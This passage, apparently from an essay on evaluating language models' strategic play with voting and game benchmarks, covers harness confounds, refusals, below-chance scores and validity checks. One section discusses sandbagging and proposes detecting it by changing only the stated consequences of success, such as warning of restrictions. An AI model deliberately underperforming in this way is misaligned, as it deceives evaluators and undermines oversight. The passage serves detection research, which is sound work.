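Changing two parts of the harness at once can lead to the wrong conclusion. When Kolasani and colleagues took away the list of legal moves, o4-mini's score rose from 73% to 87%, and the main text of the paper presents this as a sign that some models do better without the list. But they had also switched to a more informative notation for the board. With that notation and the list, o4-mini scored 95%, so removing the list probably hurt it, as the paper's appendix recognises. (With 30 games per setting, the drop from 95% to 87% could also be luck.)

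The voting benchmark also has a harness problem. Its prompts tell the model to output only a ballot, and the planned settings limit each response to 256 tokens, or perhaps 200 words. There may be up to 120 ballots to consider, so a model that can't count votes without writing out the steps has almost no room to work. If a reasoning model's hidden working counts towards the limit, it may run out of tokens before it produces a ballot. A low discovery rate under these settings would be weak evidence of inability until someone repeats the test with a higher token limit.

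A quick check is to run scripted players through the same software as the models. A player that acts randomly should match the calculated random baseline, and one that chooses the oracle's actions should get full marks. If either one doesn't, the fault is in the harness or the scoring code.

### Voters who choose to be honest

Always voting honestly gives a discovery rate of 0%, below the 22% for random ballots. But a model that follows this rule may still be able to identify which ballot would help.

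The benchmark's four prompts are meant to separate willingness from skill. They describe the election identically but frame the task differently:

- The *sincere* prompt asks for a ballot that follows the voter's true preferences.
- The *strategic* prompt allows any valid ballot and sets the goal of getting the best possible winner for this voter.
- The *civic* prompt mentions that honest voting is important for collective decisions, then asks for a ballot.
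- The *expert* prompt addresses the model as a specialist in voting theory and asks for the ballot with the best achievable winner.

A model that scores 0% under the sincere prompt has followed its instructions. If it also scores 90% under the strategic prompt, it can vote strategically and does so when asked. An average over all four prompts would hide this. A model that voted perfectly under the strategic and expert prompts and honestly under the other two would average 50% without making a mistake.

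Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues expect more discoveries under the strategic prompt than under the sincere one, and more still under the expert prompt. They suggest that if the expert prompt helps, failures under ordinary prompts may come from the task's wording rather than a lack of strategic ability. That is plausible, since both prompts set the same goal. But prompts can also supply strategy. Duffy and colleagues rewrote their Diplomacy prompts to discourage holding and demand attacks. One small model, Mistral-Small, reduced its share of hold orders from 58.9% to 24.1%, and another, Devstral-Small, won nine games out of ten instead of three. Because the new prompts included the strategy, the better results don't show that the models would have found it themselves.

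The elections in which no dishonest ballot helps provide a second check, because a model that votes dishonestly only when it helps must have used some information about the election. This check can't show why a model votes honestly in every election, even under the strategic prompt. The model may be unwilling to manipulate, or it may be unable to find a better ballot and default to the honest one.

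A neutral version of the task would help to distinguish a model that can't vote strategically from one that chooses not to. Researchers could show the model several possible ballots and ask who would win with each one. They could also describe the same election as a machine with levers and lights, without mentioning voting or honesty. A model that solves the neutral version but votes honestly in the election probably has the skill and chooses not to use it.

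Refusals need similar care because they can be recorded as invalid responses. A model that replies "I would rather not vote strategically" has made a choice, but the parser finds no ballot. In chess, a refusal to move would be scored as a forfeit. Researchers have to read a sample of the invalid responses to estimate how many are refusals.

A discovery rate below that of random ballots means that a model is failing to exploit the available actions, as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues say, but it is not evidence that the model is unable to. Their honest baseline is one counterexample. Another would be a model that submits a dishonest ballot in only 20% of the manipulable elections but succeeds every time it does. Its discovery rate would be 20%, slightly below the 22% for random ballots.

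A better measure of skill is the share of dishonest ballots that succeed. In manipulable elections, every valid dishonest ballot counts as either a discovery or a near miss, so the calculation needs only those two rates. (All the players except the random one are invented.)

| Player | Discovery | Near miss | Success per dishonest ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0% | 0% | undefined |
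| Selective | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Random ballots | 22.01% | 70.75% | 23.7% |
| Confused | 15% | 80% | 15.8% |

The selective and confused players both score below the random discovery rate, but only the confused player is bad at choosing dishonest ballots. The measure can overstate the skill of a model that tries only the easiest elections, so researchers should compare it with the random rate for the elections the model tried. The honest player makes no attempts, so its skill is unknown.

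### When blind choice would do better

A score reliably below chance contains information, because a player without any information would have done better. Suppose each instance has three options, one of them correct, and a model is right only 10% of the time. Someone who discards the model's answer and picks one of the other two at random will be right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for an ordinary guess. With $k$ options and a success rate of $m$, discarding the model's answer gives a success rate of

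$$\frac{1-m}{k-1},$$

which is higher than $1/k$ whenever $m$ is lower than $1/k$. With two options, a model that is right 20% of the time becomes right 80% of the time if we reverse its answers.

A model can beat the random baseline without understanding the instance. In the voting benchmark, honest ballots never succeed by definition, so discarding them raises the random success rate from 22.0% to 23.7%. A score of zero on a small sample may not show much either, since random ballots fail in all 20 elections of a typical Borda group about 6% of the time.

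A score below chance may come from systematic error. Suppose a model counts votes perfectly but reads its preference ranking backwards, so it treats the last candidate as its favourite. In the benchmark's 20 manipulable plurality elections with three candidates, an honest vote always elects the voter's last choice, so the model votes to keep that candidate winning. It fails in all 20, which would happen to a random player about three times in 10,000.

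Another possible cause is sandbagging, in which a model can find the right action but deliberately chooses a worse one. In these 20 elections, a sandbagging model could submit exactly the same ballots as the model that misreads its ranking, so researchers would need evidence beyond the ballots to tell the two apart.

The easiest test is to correct the suspected misunderstanding by stating in the prompt that c is the voter's favourite and a the least preferred. A model that misread the ranking should improve immediately, while one that underperforms on purpose has no obvious reason to. Researchers can also rescore the original ballots with the preferences reversed. If the ballots are then nearly perfect, one simple mistake explains them all, and there is less reason to think the model was hiding its ability.

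Correct answers to the neutral questions would show that the model can count votes. It needs that ability to underperform deliberately, but the model with the reversed ranking could answer the questions too, so correct answers don't prove that the underperformance is deliberate. Training the model on a few correct examples is also inconclusive, because a rapid improvement could mean either that the examples revealed a hidden ability or that they cleared up a misunderstanding.

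The most direct evidence of deliberate underperformance comes from changing the consequences of success while keeping the election the same. Half the prompts could state that a high score will lead to restrictions on the model, and the other half could contain an equally long statement about something harmless. If the model does badly only when told about the restrictions, lack of skill is a poor explanation. The difference should appear with several wordings, because models can react to small changes in a prompt for unrelated reasons. Written reasoning in which the model plans to fail would strengthen the case, but its absence wouldn't rule out deliberate underperformance.

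A model hiding its ability would attract less attention by scoring near the random baseline than far below it, so chance-level results don't rule out deliberate underperformance either. One warning sign would be equal failure rates on trivial and difficult instances, because a weak player that isn't underperforming on purpose usually gets at least the trivial ones right.

| Possible cause | Typical evidence | Useful test |
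|---|---|---|
| Invalid output | Many unreadable answers, better results on the rest | Repair the format, or substitute random valid actions |
| Harness | Scores that change with the board format or the space for working | Put the state and valid actions in the prompt, and run scripted players |
| Honesty or refusal | Honest ballots or refusals, with few failed attempts | Ask explicitly for the best ballot, then pose the problem in neutral terms |
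| Lack of skill | Valid attempts that succeed about as often as random ones | Try easier instances and ask about single steps |
| Systematic error | Scores reliably below chance, with mistakes that fit one wrong rule | Correct the suspected misunderstanding |
| Deliberate underperformance | Ability that disappears when success has a cost | Change only the stated consequences |

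## What a score near the oracle does not show

Suppose a model submits an optimal ballot in 97% of the voting benchmark's manipulable elections and votes honestly in nearly all the others. (The result is invented.) To call this model a capable strategist on the strength of its score, one also has to assume that:

- finding the best ballot took strategic reasoning, not just patient counting,
- the model worked out the answers and didn't remember them,
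- it would also do well without seeing everybody else's ballot,
- the benchmark's payoff is what a sensible voter would pursue,
- no simple rule would have done about as well.

Any of these can be false even if the score is accurate.

### Trying every ballot

With five candidates, the model chooses among 120 rankings or 32 approval sets. If writing out the count for one ranking takes about 50 tokens, writing out all 120 takes about 6,000. Current models are often allowed far more than that. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark of 100 chess positions, allows a million output tokens for each position. A model that can run code doesn't need to write out the counts, because a dozen-line loop reproduces the oracle.

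A model that scores near the oracle by running the same loop has shown that it can count votes many times without error. One can argue that this is computation rather than strategy, since the oracle is not considered a good strategist for running that loop.

Strategy is partly computation. A player finds the winning move in Nim by working through the positions, and chess players spend much of their time on what they call calculation. The programmer who wrote the voting oracle also had to realise that the other ballots stay fixed, that a ballot need not match the voter's preferences, and that only the winner matters. A player who starts from a description in words has to find the same formulation before computing anything.

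Some models can turn an unfamiliar game into something they can search, which is hard to dismiss as mere counting. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of these games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves.

The reply seems right in general, but it supports the voting benchmark less, because the strategic prompt explains the rule, lists the other ballots, permits any valid ballot and states the goal. Most of the problem is therefore already formulated, and the remaining task is largely counting.

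The easiest way to find out how much a score depends on enumeration is to run the same elections with and without a code tool. If a model succeeds only with the tool, it can work out what to compute but can't do the computation unaided. If it fails even with the tool, it probably can't work out what to compute, and researchers can usually find the mistake in its program.

A second check is to use larger elections. Seven candidates can be ranked in 5,040 ways, which would take about 250,000 tokens to write out, and the rankings of ten candidates would take about 180 million. The score of a model that lists every ballot should therefore drop sharply somewhere between those sizes. The score should decline more slowly if the model uses the structure of the rule, for instance by noticing that its candidate only has to survive the first elimination. The fast algorithm for instant-runoff voting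 can still compute the exact best payoff at these sizes. A model with a code tool can list every ballot for ten candidates, so testing it requires fifteen or more.

If a benchmark uses only an easy version of a game, a near-perfect score can hide poor performance on harder versions. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models win over 90% of their games at the easiest setting of this computer card game, but at most 20% at the hardest.

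The third check is to reduce the model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before it answers. The score should fall if it depends on long enumeration. But the setting is an unreliable measure of how much work the model does. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort in the standard harness, and 96.7% with effort set to "none" in a harness that carries its private reasoning over from one request to the next. Counting or capping the tokens the model uses is safer. The voting benchmark's cap of 256 tokens would be useful as one condition among several, since a model can't write out 120 counts in that space.

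### Familiar games and secret ones

Many books and web pages give perfect strategies for tic-tac-toe and rock-paper-scissors, so a model that plays these games perfectly may be repeating what it read. In chess, testing a model on new positions prevents it from repeating answers it has already seen. Epoch AI had a chess engine play games that began with six random moves by each side, then searched them for positions with a single best move. It removed positions where that move was an obvious capture. But a model has still read a great deal about chess, and developers can train it on similar puzzles.

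Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) keeps the game itself secret. The benchmark has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. A program samples random games, plays them to the middle and keeps positions with one best move. The model receives the position as text and submits a move. An illegal move counts as wrong. A response without a recognisable move also gets no credit, but it goes into a separate "unanswered" category so readers can distinguish missing answers from bad moves.

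The secrecy is there to stop developers from preparing for the test. The model presumably still has to know what it is playing to make a legal move, so it can draw on everything it has read about the parent game. Outsiders can't check the answer key, because Epoch AI publishes neither the prompt nor any positions, and outside checks do find faults. An audit of the chess puzzles in October 2026 found, among other things, that several Claude configurations often ran out of tokens before submitting a move.

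Both sets are also biased because they include only positions with a single best move. This makes scoring simple, but it leaves out the many positions in a real game where several moves are about equally good. A model could solve all 100 puzzles and still drift into bad positions when no move is decisive.

Preparation for one game can produce a near-perfect score that doesn't carry over to another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test from early 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness hand-written for one of the benchmark's games, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Nobody could have told from the 97.1% alone that the model would fail on the second game. Later models do much better on unfamiliar games, and Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness.

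### Fifty card games from a generator

The best protection against remembered solutions is a supply of games that nobody has played. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates two-player betting games with hidden cards. The program first samples the sequence of phases in a game, such as betting, an auction or a simultaneous choice. It then samples the deck, the hand sizes, the betting order, when players may peek at a card and how to compare hands at the end. Software assembles the rulebook from a short text for each component.

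One game deals each player three cards from a deck of eight (the ten, jack, queen and king in two suits). Between two rounds of betting, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. At the end, each hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus three for a pair of jacks and minus three for each king. A player who valued kings as highly as in ordinary poker would lose chips.

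Random play helps filter out bad games. The program rejects a game if random players need more than ten moves each on average, or if one seat wins more than 65% of the decided deals. It also rejects games with rules that almost never come into play. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed. Shadarevian and colleagues then chose 50, each time taking the game that differed most on six preliminary measures of complexity from those already chosen.

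Nine models played each other in April and May 2026, and three more joined in September, for a total of 40,412 matches. Two models play the same deal twice with the seats swapped, and the result is the difference in chips. They have no memory of earlier deals. GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated strength, at 0.72 chips per game above the average, and Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, has the lowest, at 2.56 below it.

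Models of similar overall strength were good at different games. To describe these profiles, Shadarevian and colleagues measured five properties of each game by simulation:

| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations a player can face |
| Temporal contingency | How much the best action depends on later cards and choices |
| Opponent dependence | How much the best action depends on who the opponent is |
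| Private information | How much a player gains by planning around its own cards |
| Precision | How much a slightly wrong action costs |

Gemma 4 31B, a model close to the average, gained 0.19 chips per game for each standard deviation of private information. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra gained most where the best action depended on how the rest of the deal unfolded. Variation from particular models suiting particular games was about a third as large as variation in general strength. Without Llama, whose very low score inflates the differences in general strength, the ratio was about two thirds, though with a wide margin of error. Only 11 of the 60 links between a model and a property were statistically significant, so the individual profiles are less certain than the finding that profiles differ.

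A single average therefore omits information that matters to anyone choosing a model for one kind of task. But there is also good evidence of a general ability. The researchers predicted the models' strengths on ten new games before anyone played them, and the predicted ranking correlated at 0.96 with the actual one. For ten games without betting, the correlation was 0.83. Games reproduced the overall ranking equally well regardless of how closely they resembled two small poker games with published solutions. That is hard to explain if the strong models are reciting poker solutions. They may well use general knowledge about bluffing and betting, but a good strategist should have that knowledge.

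An exact upper reference is also of limited use for the generated games, because Shadarevian and colleagues could solve only 27 of the 50. In those 27, five frontier models broke even against equilibrium play, the best possible result, while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra made no measurable mistake in 99.1% of its decisions. These results do not show that the frontier models have mastered the whole family, because they cover only the solved games.

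The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips per game on the full set and 5.6 on the eight hardest games. Part of the increase comes from higher stakes. After correcting for these, the gap on the hardest games is 1.35 times as large as on the full set. The researchers could score individual decisions in only two of the 16 games in the hardest third, because exact answers were available mostly for games in which the leading models were already nearly perfect.

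The researchers also varied the reasoning effort in four model families. The high setting won more chips in each family, by 0.06 to 0.53 per game, but only the largest gain was statistically significant. With 260 pairs of results, the experiment was too small to show how much of the models' strength depends on longer calculation.

### When the other ballots are hidden

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues show the model all the other ballots to separate strategic reasoning from forming beliefs about other people. They add that success in this setting doesn't imply success in a large real election, where polls are noisy and the law restricts what voters can do.

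Some hidden facts matter more than others. Suppose the two other voters in the earlier three-candidate plurality election choose their top candidate at random. The model's voter still likes c best, then b, then a.

| What the voter knows | Best policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the other ballots | Always vote for c | 11/9 |
| Who would win if the voter were honest | Vote for b if the answer is a, otherwise for c | 13/9 |
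| Both ballots | The oracle's choice | 13/9 |

Knowing who would win if the voter voted honestly is as useful as seeing both of the other ballots. If that winner is a, there are two possibilities. Either both of the others voted for a, and no other vote helps, or one voted for a and one for b, and a vote for b elects b. In larger elections, knowing this winner is usually not enough.

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) tested how well a voter with limited information can manipulate elections under eight voting rules. They trained over 100,000 small neural networks of 26 sizes for elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its voter's preferences and one of six kinds of information about the election, ranging from the winner under honest voting to the exact margin between every pair of candidates.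 The network then picked a ranking of the candidates to submit as its vote. In training, every optimal ranking counted as correct.

Holliday and colleagues compared the networks' average gain over honest voting with that of an ideal manipulator who sees all the ballots. With limited information, the networks manipulated very profitably under the Borda count but gained little under instant-runoff voting, although the ideal manipulator did well there. In the voting benchmark, the oracle's average gain is the same under both rules, so a model that matched the oracle on the full set would look equally able under both. If the ballots were hidden, however, it might be able to manipulate profitably under only one.

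Under instant runoff, networks given only the winner under honest voting achieved 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain. Under Minimax and Split Cycle, two rules based on pairwise comparisons, networks with the same information made almost no gain or even a loss. As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator gained more, but the networks achieved a smaller share of that gain.

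The ideal manipulator knows facts that the networks could not have known, so a network's shortfall reflects both poor learning and missing information. A fair oracle would have only the network's information. This is feasible when the information is simple, such as the order of the candidates by first-place votes. A program can generate many random elections, keep those that match the poll and find the ballot with the best average result. The method quickly becomes impractical when the poll gives exact margins, because so few random elections match them. The networks were also simple and learned from examples, and a language model that can reason about the rule might do better.

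Shadarevian and colleagues ran a related experiment in which language models played against fixed programs. In one condition, the model received a full description of its opponent's strategy. In five small games, the researchers could compute the best and worst possible responses to each program, which they scored as 1 and 0.

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
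| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. The two stronger models matched the oracle when they were shown the opponent's strategy, but scored lower by a fifth to almost a third of the scale when they were not. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because a single deal reveals little about an opponent, and even a perfect reasoner would have scored below 1. But a benchmark that always disclosed the opponent's strategy would have given both models perfect scores and missed the drop.

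### A payoff somebody had to choose

When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the payoffs also affect which ballot is best. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 for electing c, b and a, only their order matters as long as every ballot has a certain outcome. Suppose instead that one ballot elects b for sure, and another elects c with a probability of 60% and a with 40%. The second ballot is worth 1.2 points on average and the first is worth 1, so an oracle that maximised the average would choose the second. But to a voter who likes b almost as much as c and thinks a would be a disaster, b might be worth 1.8 points. The first ballot would then be better by 0.6 points, and the oracle would have chosen the wrong ballot for that voter.

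The scale also gives no credit for honesty. A voter who would rather be honest than gain a single place will pass up at least 74% of the manipulable elections, so their discovery rate can't exceed 26%, even if they understand every election perfectly. A score near the oracle shows that the model was willing to misreport as well as able to. If it scored that high under the civic prompt, which stresses honest voting, some people would regard the result as a fault.

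However, an honest ballot is not always better for the voters as a group. The benchmark also records how a ballot changes the average payoff of all the voters, though this doesn't count towards success. In the three-voter election, electing b instead of a moves the model's voter up one place and the second voter up at least one, while the first voter drops at most two, so the strategic ballot can't lower the total and may raise it.

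People don't always maximize the stated payoffs, even in much simpler games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide \$10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A player who cares only about money should accept \$1. Many people refuse it because they resent the offer or want to be known for refusing low offers. A benchmark that counts every refusal as an error measures agreement with its payoff table, and a model trained to satisfy people might reasonably fail it.

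A model can also be close to the theoretical optimum while misjudging people. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to predict the outcomes of 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, most of them new. The variants had different board sizes or gave one player an extra move. About 20 people judged each game before playing it, and each model answered 20 times. For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the outcome under perfect play.

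Collins and colleagues measured agreement with R², which is 1 if one set of predictions accounts for all the variation in another and 0 if it accounts for none. When compared with perfect play, people's judgements scored 0.62, while OpenAI's models rose from 0.50 for o1 to 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5. The models' agreement with the human judgements also rose from o1 to o3, but fell with GPT-5. They found that instructions could bring o3 closer to the theoretical answer, but that it was harder to get GPT-5 to imitate a novice.

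The decline is between two 2025 models from one company, which were asked to judge games rather than play them. The question was also ambiguous, since the expected outcome of a game depends on who is playing. GPT-5 may have assumed perfect players, and people may have assumed players like themselves. The difference still matters for strategy, because if perfect play leads to a draw but novices who move first usually win, someone betting on a match between novices needs the human answer. A model can score near the oracle against a perfect opponent and still predict its actual opponents poorly.

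### A rule-based rival in Civilization

Two players can behave very differently and still get similar scores. In *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), seven LLMs played the computer game *Civilization V* in matches of up to eight players. Players build up civilisations over hundreds of turns and can win by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. The LLM sets priorities, such as how much to invest in expansion, and the game's built-in program moves the units.

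The same program also has a strategic module, which experts wrote as a set of rules and improved over more than a decade. With its rating fixed at 1500, no LLM was consistently better. The best setup, with Kimi K2.5, reached 1503. A null agent that kept all priorities at their defaults and picked technologies and policies at random was rated 1339. All the LLMs beat it, so they contributed something, but a set of rules that can't read a sentence contributed as much as the best of them. (The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.)

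Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rated 1497 in one setup, although it spent 65% of its time pursuing a science victory. The rule-based module changed its goal about 20 times per game, while most LLMs changed theirs between two and six times, usually when they were already losing. A rating near 1500 therefore doesn't show that a player adapts well to the situation. For small exact tasks, the corresponding precaution is to score simple rules, such as always voting for one's second choice, alongside the model.

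Chen and colleagues' way of testing their measurements is useful for other benchmarks too. An eight-player game produces only one winner, so they trained several statistical models to estimate each player's chance of winning from the state of the game on every turn. They then applied three checks:

- **Predictive validity** asks whether the estimates forecast the actual winner. On games not used for training, their preferred model ranked a winner above a loser 86.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a forecast from the game's own score.
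- **Construct validity** asks whether the estimates depend on things that plausibly matter. Falling behind in technology lowered a player's estimated chances, as it should. Current military strength hardly mattered, even in games won by conquest, perhaps because the game's score already includes it.
- **Convergent validity** asks whether different methods agree. Ratings from seven estimators had an average rank correlation of 0.925.

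The checks support the claim that the estimates track who is winning. They support less strongly the claim that the ratings measure strategic ability, because an estimator can correctly identify who is ahead without any information on why. The agreement of 0.925 between methods is also less impressive than it looks, because all seven learned from the same games and most used the same features.

An exact oracle doesn't need an estimator, but the same three questions apply to the step from a score to an ability:

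| Check | Evidence that would support a claim of strategic ability |
|---|---|
| Predictive | Scores on small elections forecast results in larger elections and in other strategic games |
| Construct | Success falls when the model's ballots are scored in other elections, and errors increase where the rule requires more steps |
| Convergent | The model's ballots agree with its answers about who would win, and with its choices in a neutral version of the task |

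Predictive evidence is probably the most valuable and the hardest to get. It also has to rule out that the score reflects only general competence, which would predict success at almost anything. Shadarevian and colleagues tested this with six further games, including a market and a negotiation. Their ranking of ten models correlated at 0.95 with the ranking on the new games. The correlation was still 0.90 after they controlled for the models' scores on LMArena, a general leaderboard. With only ten models, the second figure could be anywhere between 0.34 and 1, but the voting benchmark has no comparable evidence.

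### Why small exact tasks are still worth having

The features that make a near-perfect score ambiguous also make a failure easier to interpret. Suppose a model has only six rankings to choose from, and each guarantees a particular winner. If the model also has room to work and a plain instruction to get the best winner, a failure can't be due to missing information or an unclear goal. In *Civilization V*, by contrast, a loss may come from a bad plan, from the program that moves the units, or from not knowing what an offence setting of 75 does. A failure on the ranking task is still evidence only about the skill it tests, since a model that miscounts Copeland scores may play poker well.

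Exact tasks also let researchers change one condition at a time and recompute both references for each version. In the three-candidate example, replacing the two ballots with the name of the honest winner leaves the best possible average at 13/9 and the random baseline at 7/9. If a model averages 13/9 with the ballots but 11/9 with only the name, it has failed to work out what the name implies about the other voters, because the name alone provides enough information to average 13/9. A score from a full game of *Civilization* could not identify this failure so precisely.
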